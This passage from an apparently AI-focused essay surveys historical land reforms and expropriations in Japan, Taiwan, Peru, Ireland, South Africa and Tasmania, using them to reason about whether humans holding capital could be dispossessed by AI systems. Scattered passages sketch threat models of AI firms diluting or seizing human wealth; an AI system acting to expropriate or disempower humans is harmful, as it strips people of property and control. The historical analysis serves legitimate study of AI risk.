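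The tenants' numbers mattered more as a reason for the Americans to support reform. Communists in Russia and China had won peasants over with promises of land, and Wolf Ladejinsky, an American adviser on the reform, wanted to offer Japanese farmers an alternative and gain allies against communism. Once somebody else had overcome the landlords' resistance, tenants could do a great deal, because they had half the elected seats on the land committees and knew who farmed which field.

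Taiwan's reform followed a similar pattern. The Nationalist government lost mainland China to the Communists partly because it had lost the peasants' support, and it fled to Taiwan in 1949. It had few ties to the island's landlords, and it had crushed an uprising there in 1947, killing thousands. In 1953 it forced landlords to sell holdings above about three hectares of average paddy land. Chiang and colleagues estimate that the tenants paid about 32 per cent of the market value. The landlords received bonds and overvalued shares in state companies, which were hard to sell. In both Japan and Taiwan, the reform was imposed by outsiders who had no estates there to lose.

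### Whether farming needed the landlords

The usual favourable account is that ownership gave farmers a reason to work harder and invest more, so output rose. Ouchi broadly agrees. *Tillers of Prosperity* (Kitamura 2022) supports part of this account, finding that the reform led Japanese farmers to use more low-cost machines once these became available. But rents were often close to a fixed quantity of rice. A tenant on a fixed rent already keeps any increase in the crop, so ownership adds less to his incentive than it would if his rent rose with the harvest.

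In *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan* (1999), Kawagoe concludes that the reform succeeded politically but had little effect on farm output. Small tenants became small owners and went on farming much as before. He thinks the postwar growth in output may have come from better technical knowledge and renewed supplies of fertiliser, which had been scarce.

The legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer is the land reform's harshest critic. In *The Fable of Land Reform*, Ramseyer (2012) found that productivity grew most slowly in the areas of Japan where the reform transferred the most land, and he concludes that the reform probably held farming back. The journal version (Ramseyer 2015) explains this through credit. A landlord who leases out a field is in effect lending to the tenant, who gets the use of expensive land without buying it. Local landlords knew which farmers were reliable and banks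 did not, so on this view even idle landlords provided a useful service.

Ramseyer's comparison is suggestive, but tenancy was not randomly distributed. Chiang and colleagues show that the reform was most intensive on the plains, where farming may already have been more productive and had less room to improve. Growth there could therefore have been slower for reasons other than the reform.

Kim and Wang (2024) addressed this problem more directly in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*, using records from around 250 townships. They estimated the effects of distributing public land and breaking up private estates separately. Most of the public land had belonged to Japanese companies and settlers, so for that part of the reform they used the share of each township that had been in Japanese hands in 1941. For the private estates, they compared townships with more land in holdings just above the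 three-hectare limit to townships with more just below it. Neither measure was related to earlier growth in rice yields, so later differences were more likely to come from the reform.

In the average township, distributing public land raised rice yields by 6.1 per cent, about a sixth of the total growth in yields between 1950 and 1961. Kim and Wang think the main reason was that farmers no longer had to grow sugar cane for the state sugar company and could plant a second crop of rice. Breaking up private estates transferred twice as much land but had no detectable effect on yields. It also made the median farm much smaller, which may have cancelled out any benefit of ownership.

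Private landlords lost their land only when the estates were broken up, so the estimate for the breakup matters most for D. Removing the landlords apparently neither raised nor lowered the rice harvest much. Even in Ramseyer's account of Japan, the reform slowed growth but caused nothing like the collapse under War Communism. The evidence does not settle whether land reform is good for farming, but it suggests that D was small in both countries.

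### What happened to other owners

Other owners besides landlords also lost property in occupied Japan. Japan's Ministry of Finance describes emergency measures of February 1946 that froze bank deposits, forced people to exchange their banknotes for new ones and included checks on their assets. Inflation ruined the holders of government bonds, just as it ruined the landlords' compensation. Early in 1947 the government also imposed a capital levy, a one-off tax on wealth, with rates above 70 per cent on the largest fortunes. Some owners paid a smaller share of their property's current value than the official rates, because the government valued property at 1939 prices. Grad knew a landowner who paid the levy on his property by selling three clocks on the black market. The levy must have fallen harder on people who held their wealth in cash and deposits, since using 1939 prices did not lower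 the assessed value of those assets.

The Occupation also broke up the *zaibatsu*, conglomerates such as Mitsui, Mitsubishi and Sumitomo that families controlled through holding companies. A government commission took the shares that the holding companies and the families owned, and sold them to employees and the public. The families received bonds that they could not sell for ten years, by which time inflation had destroyed most of the bonds' value. At Mitsui and Sumitomo, hired managers had run much of the business for decades, so the firms could continue without their owners. The Occupation also barred many senior executives from their posts, but younger managers replaced them.

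These families are a closer match for passive owners of AI capital than the landlords are. They owned shares in modern companies and lost them on terms similar to the landlords', so owning industrial property did not in itself protect them. Japan's expropriation was selective, but it did not simply take land and spare industry.

The expropriations stopped, however. A law of December 1947 allowed the Occupation to split up large companies, and officials listed 325 as candidates. By then the United States was more worried about communism than about Japanese monopolies, and officials split only 11. Many former zaibatsu companies later regrouped around banks and shareholdings in one another, but without the families in control. Miwa and Ramseyer report that the economy grew by half under the Occupation, then tripled by 1960 and tripled again by 1970. Private companies did much of the investing,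 which they would hardly have done if they had expected to lose their factories.

The new landowners helped make other property safer, because farmers who now had something to lose became slightly more conservative. Chiang and colleagues compared 6,408 towns and villages in the 1955 election, allowing for how each had voted in 1947, just before the land transfers began. Where the share of households receiving land was one standard deviation higher (about 25 percentage points), the two main conservative parties gained 1.5 percentage points and the Socialists lost about the same. A second method, which uses the amount of flat land to predict how intensive the reform was, gives effects at least four times as large. But plains differ from hills in many ways that could affect voting, so the smaller estimate is safer. Even that shift is notable, because the Socialists had supported the reform and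 led the government during part of it.

Japan is therefore evidence against the idea that taking one group's property must frighten all other owners. Some writers expect that fear to protect humans' property from AI systems. But Japan's circumstances were unusual. Other owners could see that the Americans wanted a capitalist ally and would eventually leave. The farmers who had gained land also wanted to keep it, which left few people with a reason to start another round of expropriation.

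## Peru, 1969: army officers expropriate the landed elite

Peru's landlords lost their estates to the army that had protected them for decades. General Juan Velasco Alvarado planned the coup of October 1968 with a handful of colonels, and by 1980 the military government had taken almost half of the country's farmland. Peasants had tried to take land a few years earlier and mostly failed, so Peru is strong evidence that a landed elite can be dispossessed without a majority.

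### An army that landlords used to control

Few countries had more concentrated landholding than Peru. Michael Albertus, in *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* (2015), cites a 1961 census in which the largest 1 per cent of landowners held 80 per cent of private land. The 83 per cent of farmers with five hectares or less together held 6 per cent. On many highland estates, indigenous families farmed small plots in return for working the owner's fields, usually at sowing and harvest, when their own plots needed the most work. They were not free to leave, and the owner could take back their plots at any time.

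The landlords relied on soldiers and often paid for their help. Wealthy families took up collections to bribe officers and support a coup, and in the 1960s they bought bonds to finance a campaign against guerrillas in the Andes. If a military ruler displeased them, they used their newspapers to turn the public against him and their banks to restrict his government's credit.

Many officers resented this. Velasco's closest allies came from poor provincial families, and the army's centre for advanced studies taught that land reform would make the country more stable. Pedro Beltrán, a prime minister who also led the landowners' association, ordered the centre to drop non-military subjects, which made the officers even angrier.

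In 1963 and 1964, about 300,000 peasants occupied estates in the highlands, and the police violently broke up many of the occupations. President Fernando Belaúnde had promised land reform, but the landowners' allies in Congress made so many changes to his 1964 law that it transferred only 380,000 hectares to fewer than 15,000 peasants.

### What the government took

Velasco announced his own decree in June 1969. Time's *Latin America*, a 1969 report, describes him telling peasants that landlords would no longer live off them and threatening to crush any sabotage by the landed oligarchy. Officials and soldiers soon occupied the large sugar estates of the northern coast, which were among the most profitable farms in Peru and had been exempt under Belaúnde's law.

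The decree covered holdings above 150 hectares on the coast and above 15 to 55 hectares in the highlands, depending on the district. The government also took mills, machinery and animals, and could take a farm of any size if the owner had broken labour laws. At first owners could not contest an expropriation in the new agrarian courts. The government relaxed this rule in 1974, but owners lost 80 per cent of the 501 cases the courts decided.

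Albertus counts about 15,000 expropriated properties covering more than eight million hectares, or 45 per cent of all farmland. ICSID's *Final Award* (2022), the ruling in a later arbitration over compensation, gives slightly higher figures: 15,826 parcels and over nine million hectares. By 1979 more than 400,000 families belonged to some 1,800 new farming units, mostly cooperatives. The members were usually people who had already worked on the estate. Many would have preferred a different arrangement, but cooperatives kept the estates intact and let government technicians supervise production. Most landless labourers and indigenous communities received nothing.

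At first, landowners below the size limits had reason to think the reform would spare them, so they had little reason to defend larger landowners. Officials then began to enforce the labour clauses more strictly, and in 1975 the government lowered the limit on the coast to 50 hectares. Cabrera Morales's thesis on the Huando estate treats an early-1970s conflict between its owners and unionised workers as a turning point, after which the government broke with the landowners and carried out the reform more radically.

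Besides farmland, the same government seized oil installations, mines, banks, utilities, fishing companies and newspapers, and it gave industrial workers a share in their firms' profits and management. An owner who thought in 1969 that he was safe because owners like him had been spared so far could have been badly wrong.

### Why a dictator would turn on the rich

Albertus argues that a new dictator's greatest danger comes from the people who put him in power, in this case army officers, because they could also remove him. They cannot be sure of his loyalty while the old elite can offer him money and support for leaving things as they are. If he expropriates that elite, he gives up its support, and his backers have better reason to trust him. He also removes people who might finance the next coup, and he gains land he can use to win over groups that could organise against him. Albertus therefore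 thinks that influential theories of dictatorship, such as that of Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, are often mistaken in assuming that dictators serve the rich and that the rich have more to fear from poor voters than from dictators.

An owner's ability to resist protected him in the earlier model by making his property harder to take, but in Albertus's theory it can make him a target, because a ruler gains more from removing a powerful rival than a weak one. The officers gained more than land. Once the landlords could no longer interfere, the military government doubled the size of the armed forces and more than quintupled their funding.

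In *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), Albertus expects large-scale redistribution when rulers don't depend on landlords and few institutions can block them. *A Theory of Land Reform*, the chapter with the formal model, explains that each additional constraint on rulers makes such redistribution harder. Peru fits well, since Congress had gutted the 1964 law and Velasco governed without a Congress. The theory also predicts that a dictator whose backers come from the old elite will leave its property alone. Augusto Pinochet, who took power in Chile in 1973, went further and returned land to owners whom the previous government had expropriated.

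### How strong the evidence is

To test the theory within Peru, Albertus collected the expropriation decrees for 1969 to 1980 and compared the number of properties taken each year in 23 departments, the country's main regions. The government took more properties where landholding was more unequal and where there were more large estates. Holding other factors constant, he estimated that departments one standard deviation above average inequality had twice as many expropriations as those one standard deviation below. For an average department, the difference is about 600 properties over the twelve years, or some 315,000 hectares.

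The evidence for other explanations is weaker. Departments with more land under indigenous or sharecropping tenure did not have more expropriations, which suggests that helping the poorest was not the officers' main aim. Support for APRA, a party the army had long disliked, made no clear difference either. Guerrilla violence in 1965 was weakly associated with expropriation, but the association disappeared when Albertus tested the rival explanations together.

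These estimates are better evidence about whom the officers targeted than about why. Because the decree set size limits, departments with more large estates would have had more expropriations whether the officers wanted to destroy a rival, help farm workers or modernise agriculture. Albertus accepts that many officers supported reform on principle. The army's long quarrel with the landlords is more persuasive evidence that the officers wanted to break them. Time magazine reported that some contemporary sceptics thought Velasco wanted only prestige for his government and an end to the oligarchy's power.

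Beyond Peru, Albertus found that 12 of 18 Latin American countries had at least one large expropriation of land, natural resources or banks under a dictator from 1935 to 2008. The dictators responsible stayed in office for a median of 5 years, compared with 1.5 years for all the region's dictators. Expropriation may have helped them stay in power, but dictators who last longer also have more time to expropriate. The list includes Pinochet, who ruled for 17 years, even though he gave land back. In worldwide data going back to 1900, Albertus finds that dictatorships redistributed land more often than democracies did.

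A later study, *The political economy of land reform enactments* (Bhattacharya, Mitra and Ulubasoglu, 2019), seems to contradict him. It compiled 372 major reforms in 165 countries between 1900 and 2010, and found that transitions to democracy were associated with a greater likelihood of reforms meant to help the poor. But it counted laws passed, which can transfer much less land than they promise. Belaúnde's law transferred less than a twentieth as much land as the generals took. New democracies may well pass more reforms while dictatorships carry out more of the large seizures.

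Bagnall (2025), in *Land Reform and Political Change in the Postcolonial World*, offers some support for this reading. He identified 123 reforms in 101 countries between 1945 and 2020 and classed 86 as market-oriented because they protected property rights and relied on voluntary transfers. These reforms were strongly associated with democracy and with conditions attached to foreign aid. The other 37 used expropriation, collectivisation or state allocation, and were concentrated under authoritarian governments. Bagnall also links these 37 to left-leaning leaders, which suggests that ideology matters more across countries than Albertus found it did in Peru.

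Elected governments were therefore usually less dangerous to landlords, even though most voters owned little land. Albertus thinks many rich Peruvians reached this conclusion and supported the return to democracy because they expected it to be more predictable and to redistribute only a little.

### Peasants as a threat and as a prize

The officers might still not have expropriated the estates if there had been fewer peasants. *Autocracy and Redistribution*, in its chapter *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America*, predicts that rural pressure makes redistribution more likely. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022) goes further and argues that some autocrats redistribute land mainly to prevent a democratic change. In that case, a majority can influence a ruler without doing anything, because he fears what it would do if it could vote.

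Some of the officers had fought rural guerrillas and seen how badly the poor lived. They also wanted peasants' support, and Velasco set up a national farmers' confederation that land recipients were under pressure to join. Albertus found more expropriations where farming produced less value per worker. He takes this as a sign that many labourers were competing for land and could organise, although it might simply reflect poverty.

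But the peasants' share of the land also depended on how well organized they were, not just on their numbers. The poorest were numerous but received the least, and the reform reached the areas of guerrilla activity last. Workers on the big estates had unions and could strike or block roads, so it was more dangerous to leave them out. The neglect of the others later helped Shining Path, a Maoist group that began an insurgency in 1980, to recruit many people from communities the reform had passed over. It recruited very few from the coastal cooperatives.

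If this is right, a large idle population in an AI economy could not count on its size to win concessions, and would need some way to make trouble for a ruler who ignored it.

### What became of the bonds

The landlords nominally received compensation. The government based it on the value each owner had declared for tax, which was often far too low. Albertus cites an estimate that the payment for land was roughly 10 per cent of its 1967 market value. Nearly three-quarters of all compensation was in government bonds, to be paid off over 20 to 30 years. The government hoped the former landlords would invest their bonds in industry.

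As in Japan, inflation destroyed most of the value of the owners' compensation. According to the arbitration award, prices were rising by 80 per cent a year in the late 1970s, and inflation peaked at 12,000 per cent in August 1990. Peru also replaced its currency twice, exchanging 1,000 soles de oro for one inti in 1985 and a million intis for one new sol in 1991. The state had issued bonds with a total face value of 13.28 billion soles de oro. After the second exchange, this was about 13 new soles, or a few dollars, excluding interest.

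By the mid-1980s bondholders had stopped claiming their annual payments, and in 1992 the state closed the bank that made them. In 1996 Congress passed a law requiring the bonds to be paid at face value. The Constitutional Tribunal struck this down in 2001 as confiscation and required the state to adjust the debt for inflation, but did not specify how. When Congress approved a method in 2006, the economy ministry estimated the debt at $3.12 billion and the president vetoed the bill. In 2013 the Tribunal told the ministry to convert the bonds into dollars, but the ministry's formulas produced very small sums.

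Some holders had meanwhile sold their bonds to Gramercy, an American investment firm, which paid $33.2 million for 9,656 of them between 2006 and 2008. Unlike the original owners, Gramercy could bring a claim under the free trade agreement between Peru and the United States, and it asked for $1.8 billion. In December 2022 a majority of the arbitrators awarded it about $100 million, as Joyce Hanson reported in *Gramercy Awarded $100M Of $1.8B Peru Land Bond Claim* (2022). By Gramercy's account (2022), Peru's formula would have given it about $861,000. Peru resisted enforcement in an American court, and Law360's *Gramercy Funds Mgmt. LLC et al v. Republic of Peru* (2024) reports a settlement of $40 million. If Peru paid nothing else, Gramercy received only about $7 million more than it had spent on the bonds some sixteen years earlier.

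Most other bondholders are still waiting to be paid. In December 2025 the Constitutional Tribunal found that the Ministry of Economy and Finance had reduced the debt to a derisory amount, and gave it 60 days to issue a new method for valuing it (La República, *Tribunal Constitucional da plazo de 60 días al MEF para establecer pago*, 2026). The bondholders' lawyer, Mario Seoane, told Gestión that the old formula had sometimes valued a bond at zero (*Bonos de deuda agraria*, 2026).

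Under a decree that took effect in July 2026, bondholders may choose government bonds, state land, a swap for certain investments, or cash up to 100,000 soles a year for at most eight years. People over 65 and the terminally ill have priority (Infobae, *Bonos de la Reforma Agraria*, 2026). In August the bondholders complained to the Tribunal that the new formula used the wrong base year and the wrong American interest rate. The ministry's latest step was a resolution of 8 November that lets people whose cases had already closed apply again (El Comercio, *MEF establece lineamientos para actualización y determinación de forma de pago*, 2026).

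In August 2026 the Ministry of Culture declared about fifty agrarian debt bonds national cultural heritage. It had seized them in a courier's warehouse, on their way to Barcelona. A lawyer quoted in El Comercio's *Unos 50 bonos de la deuda agraria son declarados patrimonio cultural* (2026) thinks the holders of these bonds can no longer seek payment.

The bondholders had a valid claim and won repeatedly in the country's highest constitutional court, but the state had little to lose by making them wait. It already had the land, and it did not need the former landlords to lend it money or keep the farms running. In El Comercio's *Bonistas reclaman al TC apertura de procedimiento administrativo y revisión de fórmula* (2026), Seoane contrasts the bondholders' treatment with that of workers who had to pay into FONAVI, an old housing fund. He says the state owes some 30,000 bondholders 3 billion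 soles and owes FONAVI's contributors twice as much, yet pays the contributors regularly. He is an advocate for one side, and his figures are estimates. But the contributors are far more numerous, and they won a national referendum on repayment in 2010.

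## Ireland, 1870 to 1923: landlords are bought out and then fade

Irish landlords got far better terms than landlords in Russia, Japan or Peru. Most of their land passed to their tenants between 1870 and 1923, but most sellers received a good price, and for some years the British government added a cash bonus. Of the five historical cases, Ireland is the most encouraging for passive owners.

### Landlords, tenants and the Land War

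In the 1870s Ireland was part of the United Kingdom and had more than five million people. Fewer than a thousand families owned about half the land. Only 3 per cent of the people who occupied farmland in 1870 owned it, according to Irish Farmers Journal's *Ireland's land questions*. Outside Ulster, in the north, most landlords were Protestants who supported the union with Britain, while most tenants were Catholics who wanted self-government. Disputes about rent therefore easily became disputes about who should rule Ireland.

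Most tenants had no lease, so a landlord could in theory evict them at short notice, but many stayed for life. Guinnane and Miller (1995), in *The Limits to Land Reform*, note that between 1850 and the mid-1870s the value of farm output rose much faster than rents, and tenants kept most of the difference. Bad harvests and falling prices in the late 1870s threatened these gains. In 1879 Michael Davitt and Charles Stewart Parnell founded the Land League, which organised tenants to demand lower rents and withhold payment if the landlord refused.

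During the Land War of 1879–82, neighbours shunned anyone who took over an evicted family's farm. They also shunned landlords' agents, including Captain Charles Boycott in County Mayo, whose name became the word for the tactic. In 1880 about fifty labourers came from Ulster to bring in his harvest. The government sent hundreds of soldiers and police to guard them, which cost far more than the crops were worth. Landlords still had the law and the army on their side, but protecting them had become very expensive, and the British government paid most of the cost.

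Parliament responded in 1881 by setting up courts that could fix a "fair" rent for fifteen years. Tenants who paid it could not be evicted, and they could sell their right to the farm. Guinnane and Miller report that the courts cut rents by an average of 20.7 per cent the first time they set them and 19.3 per cent the second, so a rent of £100 would fall to about £79 and then £64. By 1919 the courts had fixed rents on about 60 per cent of Ireland's farmland.

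Landlords received no compensation for these cuts, so they had lost part of their property's value before they sold any land. It is hard to say how much, because prices for farm produce were falling and market rents would have fallen too. The cuts also lowered the price landlords later got for their land, since buyers and sellers based the price of a farm on its court rent.

### How the act of 1903 worked

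Under several acts passed before 1903, about 73,000 tenants bought their farms with government loans. The landlords received government stock instead of cash, and by 1900 few of those who remained wanted to sell. The United Irish League, a nationalist tenants' movement, and the Ulster politician T. W. Russell began to demand compulsory purchase. In the winter of 1902–03, representatives of landlords and tenants agreed on proposals for voluntary sales. George Wyndham, the minister responsible for Ireland, based the Land Act of 1903 on these proposals.

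*From landlord to rentier* (Mc Carthy, 2017) gives the example of a farm whose rent the court had fixed at £100 for a second term. Suppose the landlord and tenant agree on a price that lets the tenant pay £80 a year instead. The act set this annual payment, the *annuity*, at 3.25 per cent of the price, so the price is £80 divided by 0.0325, or £2,461. The state lends the tenant the whole sum and pays it to the landlord in cash. It also gives the landlord a bonus of 12 per cent, or £295. If the landlord invests the total of £2,757 at 3.25 per cent, he receives about £90 a year.

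The apparent loss of £10 leaves out the expenses that landlords paid from their rent. In 1905 an accountant calculated for Lord Clonbrock, a Galway landlord, that he spent £3,532 of his £9,861 annual rent on agents, repairs, taxes, loan instalments and other charges. Clonbrock would need about 21¼ years' rent, plus the bonus, to pay off the charges on his land and keep the same net income. The price in Mc Carthy's example is 24.6 years' rent, so a landlord who sold on those terms could end up better off.

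The tenant gained too. His £80 covered the interest and a small repayment of the loan, so after about 68 years he would owe nothing. Both sides could gain because the government could borrow more cheaply than either of them, and because British taxpayers paid for much of the bonus. Douglas Coghill, an MP who opposed the bill, complained that Irish unionists and nationalists had united at the prospect of "a raid on the British Treasury".

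Landlords could refuse to sell, but once three-quarters of the tenants on an estate had agreed to buy, the state could make the rest buy on the same terms.

The Duke of Leinster's estate was one of the first to be sold. Cosgrove (2009), in *The sale of the Leinster estate under the Wyndham Land Act, 1903*, describes how the young duke's trustees asked for 26 years' rent, the tenants first offered no more than 24, and the two sides settled on 25. The tenants' negotiators were mostly large farmers, and smaller tenants on poorer land complained that the price was too high for them. The 506 tenants bought about 45,000 acres for £674,516, and the trustees received a bonus of about £80,000. The sale used more than an eighth of the £5 million a year that the Treasury had set aside for land purchase.

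By March 1919, Guinnane and Miller report, tenants had bought some 285,000 holdings under the various acts, covering about half of Ireland's farmland.

### Why the government paid

Irish farming did not depend on landlords, so this was not why they were paid. Guinnane and Miller find that output per acre grew by less than 7 per cent between the 1870s and the 1910s, and they see no sign that the land acts affected it. Tenants already decided what to grow and kept whatever was left after the rent. Some did miss landlords who would wait for the rent after a bad season, because the state required its annuity on time. In the earlier model, this means D was small, much as in Japan.

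The landlords' political position mattered more, because a bill to take their estates without payment could not have passed. The Conservatives were in power in 1903 and, according to Cosgrove's *The Wyndham Land Act, 1903* (2008), were committed to voluntary sales. Wyndham had two first cousins who owned land in Ireland. Landowners also dominated the House of Lords, which could still block legislation.

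But those same politicians had supported landlords for decades without offering them such generous terms. The terms improved because the government now wanted peace in Ireland and hoped land purchase would weaken the demand for self-government. Wyndham told Parliament how much British taxpayers were spending on police to protect landlords and on courts to settle rent disputes. He could also argue that lending to tenants was safe, since the earlier buyers had cost the state nothing.

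Historians disagree about how much the tenants' agitation influenced the act. In Mc Carthy's summary, Fergus Campbell thinks the United Irish League forced the government to legislate, while Paul Bew thinks Wyndham was under no pressure from the League and saw a chance to settle the whole Irish question. Even if Bew is right, there would have been little to settle if tenants had been quiet for the previous twenty-five years. The unrest gave the government a reason to buy out the landlords, and the landlords' strength in Parliament helped them get a good price.

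Some sales were involuntary in practice. According to Advertiser.ie's *Britain washed its hands of the Irish landlord class*, Clonbrock was willing to sell only part of his estate. His tenants demanded all of it, and crowds repeatedly drove the cattle off his grazing land. By 1909 he had to give in, though he received about £250,000.

### What landlords did with the money

Terence Dooley, a historian who has studied the papers of more than a hundred landed families, calls the 1903 act a "bailout". Many landlords were deep in debt when they sold, often because earlier generations had promised incomes to widows and younger children. The Leinster estate had owed £290,000 in 1887, and its trustees had already sold paintings and silver.

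The four estates whose accounts Mc Carthy examined invested nearly all the proceeds left after paying their debts. Four is a small sample, and families who kept careful accounts may have been unusually careful with money. There are also stories of landlords who wasted the proceeds. One in Mayo is said to have spent his £19,000 bonus in a few months of high living in Canada, and the Marquess of Sligo put part of his money into a house with twelve new bathrooms.

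The families were less careful about risk. Mc Carthy finds that they almost completely ignored inflation and bought investments that paid a steady income. The Leinster trustees lent most of their money to other landowners, mainly in Britain, at about 3.5 per cent, and put only about £62,000 into stocks. The duke's family had therefore exchanged Irish rents for interest that British landowners paid, often from their own rents.

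Prices in the United Kingdom more than doubled between 1914 and 1920, so a fixed income of £90 bought less than half of what it had before the war. The standard rate of income tax rose from about 6 per cent to 30 per cent. Clonbrock had some protection because he had invested across several continents, but some of his money was in Russia, where the Bolsheviks cancelled the state's debts and nationalised industry. Ask About Ireland's *Rise and Fall* adds that death duties and local taxes rose, and that the stock market crash of 1929 wiped out many families' investments. Mc Carthy concludes that few of the families he studied could have stayed secure for long.

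Landlords in Japan and Peru also lost their compensation to inflation, but they had been paid in government bonds. Irish landlords who sold under the 1903 act received cash and could have invested it differently.

The Leinsters, by contrast, lost their income because Lord Edward FitzGerald, the sixth duke's youngest brother, sold his future right to it to a financier. He had gambling debts and did not expect to inherit. When he became duke in 1922, the financier collected the money.

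### When the protection weakened

During the war of independence that began in 1919, the police abandoned many rural barracks. British forces left most of the country in 1922, when the Irish Free State took over, and civil war followed. *Burning the Big House*, Open House's review of a book by Dooley, reports that almost 300 country houses burned down between 1920 and 1923. Ask About Ireland's *The Great War and Irish Revolution* gives at least 300 for the war of independence alone, which is probably too high if Dooley's total for the whole period is right.

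A landlord could lose his home in these attacks even if he had sold his tenanted farms twenty years earlier. The attackers had different motives. Republican fighters burned some houses so that soldiers could not use them as barracks, and others in revenge for damage done by British forces. In some places, local people wanted to drive the family out and divide the land around the house.

Many tenants had still not bought their farms when the Free State took over. In August 1923, soon after the civil war ended, it passed an act that made the remaining landlords sell. They typically received about fifteen years' rent, in bonds. Higher interest rates explain part of the fall in price, since each pound of capital now earned more, but the terms were still clearly worse. Sheehan, who studied how the act was drafted, judges it less generous to landlords than proposals made a few years earlier, but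 more generous than some people wanted.

Irish landlords still got something for their land when the state stopped protecting them, while Russian landlords got nothing. Earlier sales probably helped protect the Irish landlords who had refused to sell. By 1916 about 63 per cent of the people who occupied farmland already owned their holdings, so fewer people stood to gain from confiscation, and the new owners would not have wanted a government that took land without paying. The new state also still depended on British credit to finance land purchase.

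### Decline without seizure

Beren Millidge's account of aristocratic decline, introduced earlier, needs no seizure, only other people's capital outgrowing the landlords'.

His argument starts with new forms of capital. A landlord knew what a field could produce, and tenants had few alternatives, so he could charge them nearly everything beyond what they needed to live on. He knew much less about what a cotton mill might earn on the same site, and mill owners could choose between many landlords, so the owners kept most of the profit and used it to build more mills.

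Beren thinks it would have been difficult for landlords to sell their land and buy a share of every new industry, and that doing the equivalent is still difficult today. Most growth came from new firms in a few industries, and many of these firms needed little outside investment. Even today, an index fund mostly holds large established companies and cannot buy into every start-up. Humans would find it harder still to judge firms that AI systems had founded and ran, and each successful firm they failed to invest in would dilute their share further.

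Ireland is a useful test because the landlords were paid in cash and could have bought shares in growing industries. The Leinster trustees mostly lent to other landlords instead, much as Beren would expect. But his argument explains what happened to the money better than why the landlords sold. Most of Ireland had little industry, and the landlords gave up their land because of debt, rent cuts and organised tenants.

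Readers of the essay on LessWrong made two other replies. One is that some individual aristocrats became industrialists and did very well while their class declined. The other is that if people could build AI systems that reliably served their owners and were as capable as any others, humans would no longer be at a disadvantage in judging new industries. It would be as if aristocrats who owned a third of the capital had also had a third of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. This reply would answer much of Beren's argument, but it assumes that the hardest technical problem has been solved.

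A family can also lose most of its share of the economy without losing its livelihood. Suppose it receives half of a total income of 100, and its descendants receive 1 per cent of a total income of 100,000. The family's share has fallen by a factor of fifty, but its income has risen from 50 to 1,000.

The things people need could become more expensive as the economy grows. If AI firms bid up energy and land prices until a household's basic needs cost 2,000, the family in the example could no longer afford them, even though its income had risen twentyfold.

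A smaller share can also mean less political protection. Irish landlords lost control of county government in 1898, when elected councils took over. The House of Lords lost its power to block most legislation in 1911, and by 1923 most of Ireland had its own parliament, in which landlords had little influence. Landlords who had not yet sold had to accept the price that parliament set.

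## South Africa, 1913 to 2026: a majority dispossessed, and a minority spared

South Africa departs twice from the usual pattern of a majority expropriating a landed minority. In 1913 a white minority barred the Black majority from acquiring land in most of the country. In 1994 that majority won control of parliament, yet white South Africans still own far more farmland than any other group.

### The Natives Land Act

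The Union of South Africa's parliament passed the Natives Land Act in 1913, three years after the Union was formed. The 1911 census had counted almost 6 million people, about 67 per cent of them Black Africans and 21 per cent white. Settlers and colonial armies had already taken most of the land by conquest, but *Does the New Expropriation Act 13 of 2024 address Historical Inequalities* (Qumba, 2025) dates the legalisation of dispossession to the 1913 act.

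The act set aside about 7 per cent of the country as reserves for Black people. Outside the reserves, they could no longer buy or rent land from anyone who was not Black unless the governor-general approved. In 1936 the state promised by law to enlarge the reserves to about 13 per cent of the country, but it took decades to buy the extra land.

Sharecroppers were among the first to suffer. In the Orange Free State, many Black families farmed white-owned land with their own ploughs and oxen and gave the owner half the crop. The act outlawed this, so a family could stay only as the farmer's servants. Sol Plaatje, a journalist who travelled through the province that winter, met evicted families on the roads with their animals. One couple buried their baby at night in a grave they had no permission to dig. Most of these families did not own the land they had farmed, but from the 1950s the state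 also removed many Black communities that had bought their land before 1913.

Offenders faced a fine of up to £100 or six months in prison. Landowners did much of the enforcing, because they could give tenants notice and rely on the police to evict them. But some kept a skilled sharecropper and said nothing. The historian Charles van Onselen wrote a biography of one such sharecropper, Kas Maine, who farmed for shares for decades after the act. A court ruled in 1917 that the ban did not apply in the Cape, because Black men's right to vote there depended on property.

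Few Black men elsewhere could vote, and none could sit in parliament. The South African Native National Congress, later the African National Congress (ANC), sent a delegation to London in 1914, but the British government declined to intervene. Armed resistance looked hopeless. When some Zulu chiefs rebelled against a new tax in 1906, colonial troops killed more than 3,000 people and lost only a few dozen men.

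In Russia, landlords lost their protection when peasant conscripts stopped obeying orders. South Africa's white government did not face that risk, because a 1912 law made only white men liable for military service. It employed Black policemen but did not depend on Black soldiers to control the country.

### Why employers wanted the people they had dispossessed

The historian Colin Bundy found that many Black peasants in the nineteenth century grew grain and raised sheep for the market, and that white farmers complained about the competition. White farmers also complained that they could not find enough workers, as did the gold mines around Johannesburg, which employed about 200,000 Black men by 1913. A family that could live off its own fields needed wages less, so restricting its access to land pushed its members to work for others.

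The model in the opening section counts only the value of the property as the taker's gain, but in South Africa white employers also gained cheap labour. Taking land from productive people was therefore more attractive than the lost farm output alone would suggest.

The demand for labour also limited the harm, since employers needed workers to survive and have children. The Black population grew from 4 million in 1911 to more than 30 million in 1996. But people who could not work had much less protection. In 1967 the government declared in a circular that Black people who were no longer fit for work or had become "superfluous in the labour market" should leave white areas for the former reserves, by then called homelands. These included the old, widows and women with dependent children. The Surplus People Project, a group of researchers and activists, estimated that the state forcibly moved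 3.5 million people between 1960 and 1983, for this and other reasons.

Workers had little leverage at first, even though employers needed them. In 1920, and again in 1946, some 70,000 Black miners went on strike, and both times police and soldiers drove them back to work within two weeks. Most were migrants on short contracts whom the mines could send home and replace. By the 1970s, factories depended on workers with more training. At least 60,000 people struck in and around Durban in 1973, and many won higher pay. The government legalised Black trade unions in 1979, and in 1987 more than 200,000 miners stayed out for three weeks. The strikes helped persuade many employers that white rule was no longer good for business. The government was also under pressure from township revolts, foreign sanctions and foreign banks, which refused to renew loans in 1985.

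### Tasmania

About fifty British people founded the first settlement in Tasmania in 1803, when several thousand Aboriginal people lived on the island. The settlers soon wanted its grasslands for sheep. They had little use for Aboriginal labour, because Britain sent them convicts. By 1830 the colonists numbered more than 20,000 and had killed or driven away most of the original inhabitants.

Assadi calls the British expropriation of the Tasmanians the most plausible case he knows of a "clearly instrumentally rational total expropriation", meaning that the settlers took everything and were better off for it. On AXRP he says it should not be a model for AI systems and humans, because the gap in technology was enormous from the start and the two peoples had never belonged to the same system of property. He also says that the Tasmanians had no government the British could have negotiated with.

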